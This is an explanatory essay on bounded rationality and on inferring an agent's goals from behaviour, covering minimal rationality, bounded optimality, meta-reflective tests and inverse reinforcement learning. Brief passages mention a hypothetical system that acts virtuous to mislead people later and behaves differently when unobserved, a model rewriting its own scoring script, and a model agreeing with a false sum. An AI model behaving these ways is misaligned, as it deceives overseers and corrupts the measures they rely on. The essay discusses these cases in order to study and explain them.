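Kripke's finitude objection concerned numbers too long for anyone to take in. A finite agent also falls short of the ideal on problems that fit on a single page, because working out the answer can take too long. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) calls having limited cognitive capacity and time the finitary predicament. It applies even to a creature that could compute with the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe.

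### The cost of checking for contradictions

An ideal agent never holds beliefs that contradict one another. Suppose the delivery robot has beliefs about 100 simple statements, such as "the door is shut" and "the lift is working", none of which follows from the others. It also has beliefs that connect them, such as "if the door is shut, the lift is working or bay A is full". The textbook way to check whether all these beliefs could be true together is to write out a truth table, with one line for each way of making the simple statements true or false. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. One statement needs two lines and each further statement doubles the number, so the full table has

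2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 lines.

A computer that checked 10^18 lines of a truth table a second would take about 40,000 years to check the full table for 100 statements. For 119 statements it would take about 21 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

Real programs do better by ruling out many lines of the truth table at once, and they often finish quickly. A programmer can rewrite any check of this kind as a 3-SAT problem, a list of conditions that each offer up to three alternatives ("the door is open, or the lift is working, or bay A is full"). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and others proposed the exponential time hypothesis. It is the conjecture that the time any method needs for the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of statements, as the truth table does, though perhaps at a slower rate.

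In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, a computer language for verifying each step of a proof. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the model's algorithm, which solves 3-SAT in subexponential time and also counts the solutions. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the algorithm's running time than the written paper does, but that this bound still refutes the hypothesis.

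So the time needed does not have to grow exponentially, as it does with a truth table, but subexponential growth can still be steep. A hypothetical method that needed 2^√n steps for n statements would check the robot's 100 statements in 1,024 steps, but 10,000 statements would take 2^100 steps, as many as the original table had lines. Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the refutation is "still a theoretical result", though he thinks it could lead to much more efficient computing.

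Nobody knows whether any algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. This is the P versus NP problem. The refutation doesn't settle it because the new algorithm is slower than polynomial time.

First-order logic can express beliefs that use "every" and "some", such as "every parcel has a label that some scanner can read". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent. An agent that could always tell whether such beliefs are consistent would therefore be uncomputable, like AIXI, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not change that.

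### Some of the right actions

People nevertheless predict one another quite well by attributing beliefs and desires. In Cherniak's example, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes expected this because he knew that the opponent wanted to keep the photograph and that she believed fire would destroy it.

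Such a prediction needs some assumption about rationality. If a person could hold these beliefs and desires and still do anything at all, Holmes would have had no reason to expect the dash for the photograph. But the assumption can't be that only a perfectly rational agent has beliefs. Cherniak calls the insistence on perfection "a sulk because of human finitude". The opponent is sometimes forgetful and careless, so under that assumption she would have no beliefs for Holmes to base a prediction on.

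Cherniak proposes a weaker condition, minimal rationality. An agent with particular beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that, according to its beliefs, would help satisfy its desires. It would also draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them. Suppose someone is said to believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If they never drew even obvious, useful conclusions like "the dam will break", they could not act on their supposed beliefs and would not really have them. The agent must also avoid enough inappropriate actions, since otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually qualify as having any beliefs at all.

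Daniel Dennett had asked what could fix the standard at any point short of perfection. Cherniak answers that the agent's psychology fixes it. We expect people to make easy inferences more often than hard ones, and we don't count it against them at all if they fail to make an inference that would take longer than the life of the universe. Cherniak's 1981 example of a hard inference was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the axioms of arithmetic, but their failure to find out was no reason to deny that they accepted the axioms.

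The way memory is organised can also keep an agent from using what it knows. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes Smith, who holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. But people can keep only about six items in mind at once. Smith was looking for a light, so he thinks of the match as a source of light and doesn't recall what he knows about flames and petrol. Failing to bring related preferences to mind together can likewise explain why someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A without noticing the inconsistency.

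An observer who assumed that Smith was an ideal agent would have to conclude that he didn't know the danger or didn't mind it. If he instead knew the danger but failed to recall it, a shout of "petrol!" should be enough to make him put the match out. As Cherniak accepts, minimal rationality alone predicts very little, because it requires only *some* sensible actions. Predictions depend mostly on knowing which inferences the agent finds easy and which beliefs it is likely to bring together, and what psychologists know about this in people may not be true of an AI system.

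### Idealisations that can and cannot be undone

Jerry Fodor compared the idealised account of addition to the ideal gas laws, and economists often make the same comparison for perfect rationality. Cherniak thinks phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, is often a better comparison. If the best action depends on a deduction as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture, an actual person may do no better than chance at choosing it. Cherniak adds that theorists tend to miss such failures because they can't identify the best action either.

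It helps to distinguish idealisations that a scientist can undo from those that erase what needs explaining. A block sliding down a slope at angle θ accelerates at

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures friction. On a frictionless 30-degree slope the acceleration is 4.9 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.01 it is about 4.8, and if μ is 0.1 it is about 4.1. The frictionless plane is a good idealisation because a little friction makes a little difference, and a physicist who wants the real answer can put the friction back.

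The assumption of unlimited computation is harder to undo. An agent that can consider everything at once has no use for shortcuts, an order of search or a way of organising its memories, so a model of it leaves them out. One robot might search three moves deep, another might search deeply but with a blurred map, and a third might follow a list of habits. Without these limits, all three could become the same ideal agent, which always walks to the far parcel. We can't work out from that agent which robot we started with or how that robot would go wrong. To do that, we would need to add a whole account of how the robot works, whereas the physicist needed to add only one number.

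An engineer who already knows that the robot searches can sometimes correct the ideal model with a single number, the search depth, much as one corrects for friction. If the robot starts in the right half of the corridor, no correction is needed. But the effect of search depth isn't gradual. From the original starting place, the robot goes left whether it searches three or four moves deep, and at five it behaves like the ideal agent. A system whose resources are close to the ideal may therefore still behave differently from it.

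### Which part of the agent has the preferences?

Even a complete account of how a system works may leave it unclear where the terms of the ideal model apply. Aronowitz shows this in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* with a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which they have always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. This preference reversal looks irrational, because a dish the diner won't order should make no difference to how they rank the other two.

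The psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues modelled such reversals by assuming that a person has a fixed and consistent ranking but can consult it only through noisy samples. Noticing that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another dish gives the diner a hint that they are good. In this model, which Aronowitz calls the structural model, the diner's preferences are consistent, but the diner does not always act on them.

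She then keeps all the mathematics and changes only what counts as the preferences. Following an idea Thomas Icard developed for probabilities, she identifies them with the diner's disposition to draw one sample rather than another. Icard compares this to a Galton box, in which balls falling through rows of pegs pile up in a bell curve although nothing in the box stores one. On this dispositional model, the diner always acts on their preferences, but the preferences no longer form a fixed, consistent ranking.

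The two models predict the same choices from the same menus, so we can't tell which is right by observing choices. Decision theory doesn't help either, because an ideal agent has consistent preferences and always acts on them, so nobody ever had to say which part of it the preferences were. Aronowitz doubts that brain scans would settle the matter, because we have no agreed account of what storing a preference in a brain would involve. Simplicity helps only in extreme cases, and human choices seem to lie somewhere between the extremes. A stored ranking is the simpler explanation when someone's choices are almost perfectly consistent, but it explains hardly anything when they vary wildly.

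Suppose an AI system works like the diner, and an engineer removes the noise. The upgrade helps the system get what it already wanted if the structural model is right, but changes what it wants if the dispositional model is right. The engineer can predict the new choices without deciding between the models, because they share the same mathematics. But a developer who promises that a system's goals will survive an upgrade needs to say which part of the system has the goals for the promise to have a definite meaning.

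### The best program for the machine

Instead of starting with an unlimited agent and subtracting, one can build the limits into the definition of rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish several standards that an AI system might meet:

- A perfectly rational agent is an ideal agent that maximises its expected utility at every moment. Choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
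- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that gives the best results on its machine.

To define the last of these exactly, let M be the machine, E the environment and U a utility function that gives a number to each possible history of the environment. The best program is

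l* = arg max V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that M can run,

where V(l, M, E) = U(the history that results when M runs l in E).

If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the probability-weighted average over the possible environments. Perfect rationality is defined similarly, except that a perfectly rational agent follows the best of all conceivable rules for acting, whether or not M could carry out that rule in time.

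At least one program always meets the bounded standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and one or more of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which. A program that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time, so it would not be one of the best.

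The best program can be identified in simpler cases, such as a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program is the 5-second procedure. If it always arrives after 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure is better. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 5-second procedure has a 50% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the 7-second procedure has a 30% chance and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

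By this standard, we can't blame all of the delivery robot's failures on its hardware. Suppose it works equally often in the original corridor and in its mirror image, and starts at any of the six positions between the parcels. Exactly one parcel is then within three moves, and the robot fetches it, earning 2 on average. With a better program, the robot would fetch the visible parcel if it is worth 3 and otherwise step away from it. This program searches no deeper than the old one, but the robot always ends up with the parcel worth 3. A program that is best for one set of environments can still do badly in others. In a corridor that contained only the near parcel, for example, this program would make the robot walk away from the only reward.

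### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists apply similar reasoning to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. They specify a goal, an environment and a set of limits, work out the best strategy within those limits, and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they look for limits they have missed or revise another assumption.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone looking for a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first room that meets all four conditions. This strategy, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, saves a lot of effort, but she may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one for $149. An observer who assumed that she had chosen ideally might conclude that she dislikes travelling the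 sixth mile enough to pay $49 more to avoid it. A resource-rational analyst can instead say that she had better uses for her time than comparing every hotel in town.

An analyst who may assume any limits can explain any behaviour this way, because every behaviour is the best available within some set of limits, just as some utility function fits any behaviour. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, accepts this and requires the analyst to find the facts about the system that cause its mistakes, rather than just restrict the comparison to agents that make them. For the hotel guest, that might mean checking whether she finds better rooms when a website compares them for her.

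### Deciding how long to deliberate

If thinking uses time and other resources, an agent also has to decide how much to think. Thorstad illustrates the difficulty this creates with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Call this problem D0. The person also has to choose a method for working out the answer, which gives a larger problem, D1. Choosing that method requires a method too, which gives D2, and so on without end. It is then unclear which problem the person faces and whether it has a solution.

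Some theorists have tried to solve the whole series at once by finding a limit that it approaches. Thorstad objects that an endless hierarchy of problems has little to do with a person who can barely manage the first one. There are also technical obstacles. In an analysis by Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if the person's method of deliberation recommends the same action whatever the world is like, which would make the method useless for responding to evidence. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for an action that is good enough. But acting without further thought may not be good enough, and setting the threshold is another decision.

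Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no available action has a higher expected utility, and the same test applies to methods of deciding, taking into account the resources each method uses. A bounded agent faces only the levels at which it can do something, probably just the first few, and at a high level the best option may be not to deliberate.

A rational method can produce an irrational action. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5 cents. Double-checking every sum that looks easy would take too much effort, so even a sensible policy about when to check will let some mistakes through. An observer should therefore be slow to infer a strange goal, or even a bad method, from a single bad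 choice.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress in another way, because someone other than the agent, such as a designer, chooses the program and the agent only has to run it. Cherniak similarly suggests that people select most of their inferences without reasoning, through mechanisms they acquired by learning or natural selection. This seems right as a description. A chess program can spend a sensible amount of time on each move without having worked out that the amount is sensible. But the process that produced the program may not have found the best one. Bounded optimality is still an ideal, and a trained system may fall well short of what its hardware allows.

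### The goal is still an input

Russell and Subramanian's formula takes the utility function U as given. They describe U as external to the agent and part of the designer's problem, and note that the agent's program need not represent it. The theory therefore derives a program from a goal, but anyone who wants to know what a given system is pursuing has to infer the goal from the program.

Suppose the more valuable parcel is always the heavier one. Then the program that steps away from the cheap parcel is the best program both for a designer who wants valuable deliveries and for one who wants heavy deliveries. An observer who knew the machine and the environment, and knew that the program was optimal, could not tell from this which goal to attribute.

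Resource-rational analysis has the same gap. A psychologist who sets up a game with cash prizes usually stipulates that the player's goal is to win money. If a player does badly, the psychologist can look for a limit on memory or attention, but the player may instead have been bored and wanted to go home.

### Changing the resources

Fleig-Goldstein proposes an experiment relevant to this problem, in which the tester changes a system's resources and observes whether the system changes its strategy to keep doing as well as its new limits allow. He calls this ability a meta-reflective capacity, and argues that a system has some degree of commitment to a goal if and only if it has some such capacity with respect to that goal. He wants to find out when AI systems could be responsible for what they do, but the test is also relevant to predicting their behaviour.

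A tester can loosen or tighten a limit. If the tester loosens a limit so that a chess program can look fifty moves ahead instead of five, a rule of thumb that was excellent for choosing moves may become poor, and a program that keeps using it then fails the test. If the tester tightens a limit, steady performance counts only if the system had to do something different to maintain it. A student who does as well in a 45-minute exam as in a one-hour exam has adapted to a difficulty, but printing the exam on different-coloured paper gives the student nothing to adapt to.

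The test's most useful feature is that it can distinguish a limit from a preference. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two committed vegans who eat meat when starving on a desert island. One thinks this is wrong but lacks the willpower to resist, while the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. With more willpower, the first might stop eating meat, but the second would continue.

The same idea helps with the delivery robot, whose choices from all six starting places fitted both a shallow search for valuable parcels and a perfect search for close ones. Suppose a tester gives it enough time and memory to look five moves ahead. If it uses them and turns right, its earlier choices were probably due to its limits. If it still goes left, it may prefer close parcels, or its code may fix the search at three moves however much time and memory it has. To find out which, the tester would have to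 look at the code or try to change the search depth directly.

Such a result is evidence about the original robot only if the change did not alter its goal. An engineer who rewrites the search might also change how the robot compares parcels. The four-digit counter raises the same problem, because adding a digit could lead to either of two goals. Offering a system more time, which it may or may not use, is therefore a better test than rewriting it.

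Fleig-Goldstein also uses these tests to compare the strength of commitments. One system is more committed than another if its commitment gives way under only some of the conditions that defeat the other's. Someone who eats meat only when starving is more committed to veganism than someone who eats it when starving or at an awkward dinner party. But we can't rank someone who eats meat only when starving against someone who eats it only at awkward dinner parties.

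Fleig-Goldstein's examples from language models are old, but they show how the test might work. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it often agreed, whereas GPT-4 still answered 6. He counts the misleading message as an added constraint and GPT-4's answer as a sign of a limited commitment to getting sums right. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model could simply have learned to resist that kind of correction. A better test would vary the kind of pressure and check whether the model found new ways to reach the right answer.

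Fleig-Goldstein claims that when a system passes, the result entails that it has a commitment, rather than merely supporting that hypothesis, because on his account passing is sufficient. He treats only the inference to untested conditions as uncertain. This is true if we accept his account, but a forecaster needs that inference, and Marcus Arvan's argument about language models attacks it. The account is also permissive enough that Fleig-Goldstein is willing to say that a stream which finds its way around obstacles has a very weak commitment to flowing downhill.

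Applying the test strictly would require knowing the best strategy under each set of limits, which nobody knows even for chess on an eight-megabyte computer. In practice, a tester could only check whether the system improved with more computing resources and still performed adequately with fewer.

The tester also has to choose the goal in advance. If the valuable parcel is always the heavier one, a robot that turns right after the upgrade passes the test for both value and weight. Fleig-Goldstein accepts a more worrying case, in which a system could recycle diligently to convince people that it is virtuous, so that it can mislead them later. On his account, the system is committed to recycling as a means, and it might keep recycling however difficult the tester made it. To find out whether recycling was only a means, the tester would have to change what the system gains by it, for example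 by letting it believe that nobody was watching.

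## Working back from behaviour to a goal

A tester who changes a system's resources still has to choose a goal to test for. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour instead, and searches for goals that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning turns a reward function into a policy, and the inverse problem is to get from the policy back to the reward function. An algorithm for this needs:

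- the behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a record of some runs;
- a model of the environment, which is a Markov decision process with the reward function left out;
- an assumed planner.

Working back from observed behaviour gives the set of reward functions that would have led the assumed planner to behave that way. Many algorithms then use another rule to pick one.

### Assuming a perfect planner

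Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. Under this assumption, a reward function fits a policy π if

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a,

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

Suppose an observer of the delivery robot assumes that only the parcels carry reward. When the robot starts from its original position and fetches the near parcel, the observer already rules out the true values, 1 and 3. After watching the robot start from all six positions, the observer can only conclude that the parcels are worth the same. This answer is precise and based on complete data, but it is wrong because the robot is not an ideal planner.

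Even when the agent is ideal, many reward functions fit its behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

Rewards can also differ in ways that cancel out. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard example called potential shaping, which adds

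γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount rate, which shrinks later rewards as it did in the definition of power. Take γ = 1, and let Φ be 2 on the square just to the right of the robot's starting place and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gains 2 whenever it steps onto that square and loses 2 whenever it steps off. By the time it reaches a parcel, these gains and losses have cancelled, so an ideal robot makes the same trips as before, and an observer can't tell whether it likes the square.

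The bonus does affect the three-move robot. Its search can end with the robot on the square, before the matching loss, which gives a score of 2 rather than the 1 it would get for the near parcel. So whether two reward functions are interchangeable also depends on the planner.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If parcel values must lie between 0 and 1, applying this rule to the robot's single trip gives the near parcel a value of 1 and the far one a value of 0, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one delivery.

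### Allowing for mistakes

If an observer assumes perfect planning, one slip by the agent can rule out its true goal. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent can take any action but takes worse ones less often:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summed over the available actions b.

Here Q is calculated assuming that the agent acts optimally after the present step. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of an ideal agent.

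Treat the robot's trip as a single choice between the near parcel, worth 1, and the far parcel, worth 3. With β = 1, the probability that it fetches the near one is

e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12,

and with β = 2 it falls to about 0.02. Only the product of β and the rewards matters, so choices alone can't distinguish a careless agent with strong preferences from a careful agent with weak ones.

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this model is the standard assumption when developers train language models on human feedback, inferring what people want from which of two outputs they prefer.

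The noisy-choice model suits random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) showed that it can fail for people, whose errors are often systematic, as the delivery robot's are. Suppose an observer with β set to 1 compares the true value of the far parcel, 3, with a false value of 0.5. The robot fetches the near parcel, a choice with a probability of 0.12 under the true value and 0.62 under the false one, so the odds shift towards the false value by a factor of about 5.2. After ten such trips, they have shifted by a factor of about 15 million. The last nine trips added no information, because the robot would have made the same choice every time, but an observer using this model counts each one as new evidence.

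### Moving the parcel

An observer who doubts that the robot plans well could consider a second explanation of the original trip. Perhaps the robot plans perfectly and values the far parcel at 0.5, or perhaps it plans only three moves ahead and values the far parcel at 3. Both predict that it will fetch the near parcel, however often it repeats the trip. To separate them, the observer can move the far parcel to three moves from the start. The table gives the predictions of these and some other explanations, all of which value the near parcel at 1:

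| Planner | Value of far parcel | Far parcel five moves away | Far parcel three moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | near | near |
| Ideal | 3 | far | far |
| Three-move | 0.5 | near | near |
| Three-move | 3 | near | far |
| Ideal, with γ = 0.6 | 3 | near | far |

The robot fetches the near parcel in the original corridor and the far one after the change. This behaviour fits only the true explanation and the one in the last row, an ideal planner that discounts a reward by 40% for each step of delay. For that planner, the near parcel is worth 0.6² = 0.36 at the outset. The far one is worth 3 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.23 from five moves away and 3 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.65 from three.

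One more trip rules out the last row. The observer puts the far parcel back and starts the robot one step further right, three moves from the near parcel and four from the far one. The discounting planner would fetch the far parcel, but the robot fetches the near one. No discount rate fits both this trip and the one with the moved parcel. If the far parcel is worth f, fetching it when the distances are two and three requires γf > 1, and leaving it when they are three and four requires γf < 1.

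This reasoning assumes that the robot has the same planner in every trial, and it rules out only the explanations on the observer's list. An ideal planner would still fit every trip if its reward function gave parcels no value after more than three moves.

### What chosen experiments can identify

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much an observer could learn about an ideal agent by choosing its environments. Some ambiguity always remains, because a zero reward fits any behaviour and the scale of the rewards is as arbitrary as the scale of a utility function. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity harmless, since it makes no difference whether an agent counts its rewards in dollars or cents. Other ambiguity arises because two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment, and a different environment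 can remove it.

Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can connect a fixed set of d states in any way, the number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only as fast as log(d/ε). The observer first finds the best and worst states through a knockout contest. In each match, the agent starts in one state and can either stay there for good or move to another and stay there. One experiment can hold many matches at once, so this takes few experiments. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds, halving the range of uncertainty each time, until the agent is almost indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same gamble to construct utilities. For 100 states and rewards between 0 and 1, about 21 experiments are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

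Most observers have less control than this. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 mazes separately, with several settings of the algorithm, and even the best single maze left an average error of more than 5 on the worst-judged square. For repeated experiments, they prove that an observer who always chooses the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions can do nearly as well as the best possible plan.

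None of this protects against a wrong assumption about how the agent plans. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent normally heads for square x, but settles for square y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. They treat this as information about how much the agent values y compared with x. But an agent that could plan only ten steps ahead would do the same, even if it valued y very little.

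### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate worked out how far an agent can depart from the assumed planner before an observer infers the wrong reward function. They assume the observer has unlimited data, and they judge the inferred reward function by two tests. The weaker test requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

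An observer who assumes perfect planning fails both tests if that assumption is even slightly wrong. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model passes the weaker test for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of its mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that this observer can also pass the stricter test while being wrong about β, but not while being wrong about anything else. The delivery robot doesn't meet even the condition for the weaker test, because from the left half of the corridor it always chooses the worse parcel.

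None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the discount rate or about how the environment works. Suppose the robot really is the ideal planner with γ = 0.6 that values the far parcel at 3, but the observer assumes γ = 0.9. When the robot fetches the near parcel in the original corridor, the observer will conclude that the far one is worth less than 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Skalse and Abate were surprised by this sensitivity, because researchers tend to choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily and often can't find out afterwards which one the agent used.

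These tests are strict because they require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct discount rate would give a similar set of optimal policies, but they leave the proof to later work. Knowing enough about the reward in advance can also remove the problem. For example, if only one transition carries reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal.

### Any reward fits some planner

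An observer could try to infer the planner and the reward function together instead of assuming a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not contain enough information to infer both.

They count as a planner any function p that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer is even allowed to know the agent's policy π for every situation, and only has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, so that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every reward function R, some planner gives p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Other pairs that fit any policy include:

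- a fully rational pair, in which every action that π takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a fully anti-rational pair, in which every action that π takes earns −1, every other action earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

More generally, if a planner and a set of rewards fit the behaviour, they still fit it after one reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner seek out what it used to avoid. The delivery robot may be a three-move planner that likes valuable parcels, or one that hates them and always chooses the plan it likes least. Both make the same choice in every corridor, so no arrangement of parcels can distinguish them.

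Simplicity was a partial answer to Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so it is natural to try it here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute π by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than π.
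2. The rational, anti-rational and reward-ignoring pairs each consist of π with a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs in a pair takes hardly any extra code, so a reward function and its opposite come out about equally simple.

The shortest description of the robot's policy is probably "search three moves ahead, with values of 1 and 3", so the true pair is about as simple as any other. But the planner that ignores rewards contains the same description, with the values written inside the planner, so simplicity is no reason to choose one over the other.

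Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the problem is worse for people, because a sensible account of a person's goals is more complex than these silly ones. A sensible account has to specify how much of each choice was due to bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A list of a person's choices doesn't show how much of the price they would pay was due to bias. The claim about complexity is only a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account.

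As with AIXI, the length of a program depends on the language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express a minus sign, or "do what π does", with very little code. They also show that preferring simpler programs still doesn't single out the sensible pair when simplicity takes account of running time as well as length.

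All these pairs predict the same choices, so the theorem matters less to someone who only wants to predict what a system will do, but it matters a great deal to anyone who plans to change the planner or act on the system's behalf. A helper that served the robot's goals would bring it valuable parcels if it likes them and keep them away if it hates them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

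### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these, but they hope a small number will be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

Looking inside an agent can help identify its goal. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confident play that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a program, we might find a line that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and another that calls when this chance is above one half. That would suggest she wants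 the money, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning.

An engineer could also change the delivery robot's stored value for the far parcel from 3 to 0.5. If the robot then stops fetching it from three moves away, that is good evidence against a planner that ignores rewards, but it doesn't show whether the robot likes or hates what the number stands for. To settle that, we could assume that more time to think generally helps an agent get what it wants. A deeper search brings the robot more valuable parcels, so it probably doesn't hate them.

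We could also assume that agents learn from experience. If a chess program goes to great lengths to keep its bishops, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overrates bishops. If it gives them up more readily after losing many games, overrating is the better explanation. Assumptions like these are modest, but they may not hold. If the program learns nothing between games, its later play won't help us tell the two explanations apart.

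### How people read one another

People constantly infer each other's goals and mostly agree about them, which should be impossible if the theorem were a serious obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann reply to this objection that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

This reply seems right, though the success it explains is less impressive than it looks. Much of that success is in predicting what others will do, and every pair that fits their behaviour would give the same predictions. People also check their guesses by asking, or by seeing whether someone is grateful for help, but the answers and thanks are more behaviour, which an anti-rational pair could also explain. People agree less about how rational somebody was. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions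 in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

People's shared assumptions are probably good for judging other people, because human brains all work in much the same way, but they may not suit an AI system. When a model rewrites the script that scores it, a person may infer that it is a competent planner that wants a high score. But a hasty planner that wants to finish the task, and never considered whether the edit was allowed, could make the same edit.

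### Inferring limits together with goals

Some researchers accept the need for assumptions and assume that the agent plans in one of a set of recognisable but imperfect ways. They then infer its limits and its goal together. Evans and colleagues did this with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers a larger, later reward while both options are distant but switches to the smaller, earlier one when it is close.

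For the delivery robot, the observer could give a probability of one quarter to each of the first four rows of the table. The original trip rules out the ideal planner that values the far parcel at 3 and leaves the other three rows equally likely, so the probability that the far parcel is worth 3 is now one third. An observer who had assumed an ideal planner would have put it at zero, and no later evidence could have raised it. After the trip with the moved parcel, the probability rises to 1, but only because the observer left out every other planner, including the one that discounts.

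*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models agents that search for a while, act on what they have found, and then search again. This lets an observer infer goals even from behaviour that includes backtracking or irreversible failure. Someone who walks into a dead end may not have planned far enough ahead to see it, whereas the noisy-choice model treats the same detour as a series of unlikely errors. The algorithm also reduces computation by extending hypotheses about the agent's plan only as new actions come in.

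In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) gave each agent an unknown computation budget, which determines how long its decision procedure runs. They inferred this budget together with a model of the agents' goals in three tasks: inferring destinations from routes, working out what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. Their method did as well as noisy-choice models or better. The budgets also correlated with measures of player skill and task difficulty. This second result is more interesting, because better prediction alone wouldn't show that the method had correctly divided the behaviour between goals and limits. If the budgets only captured whatever the goals failed to explain, we would have little reason to expect them to correlate with skill.

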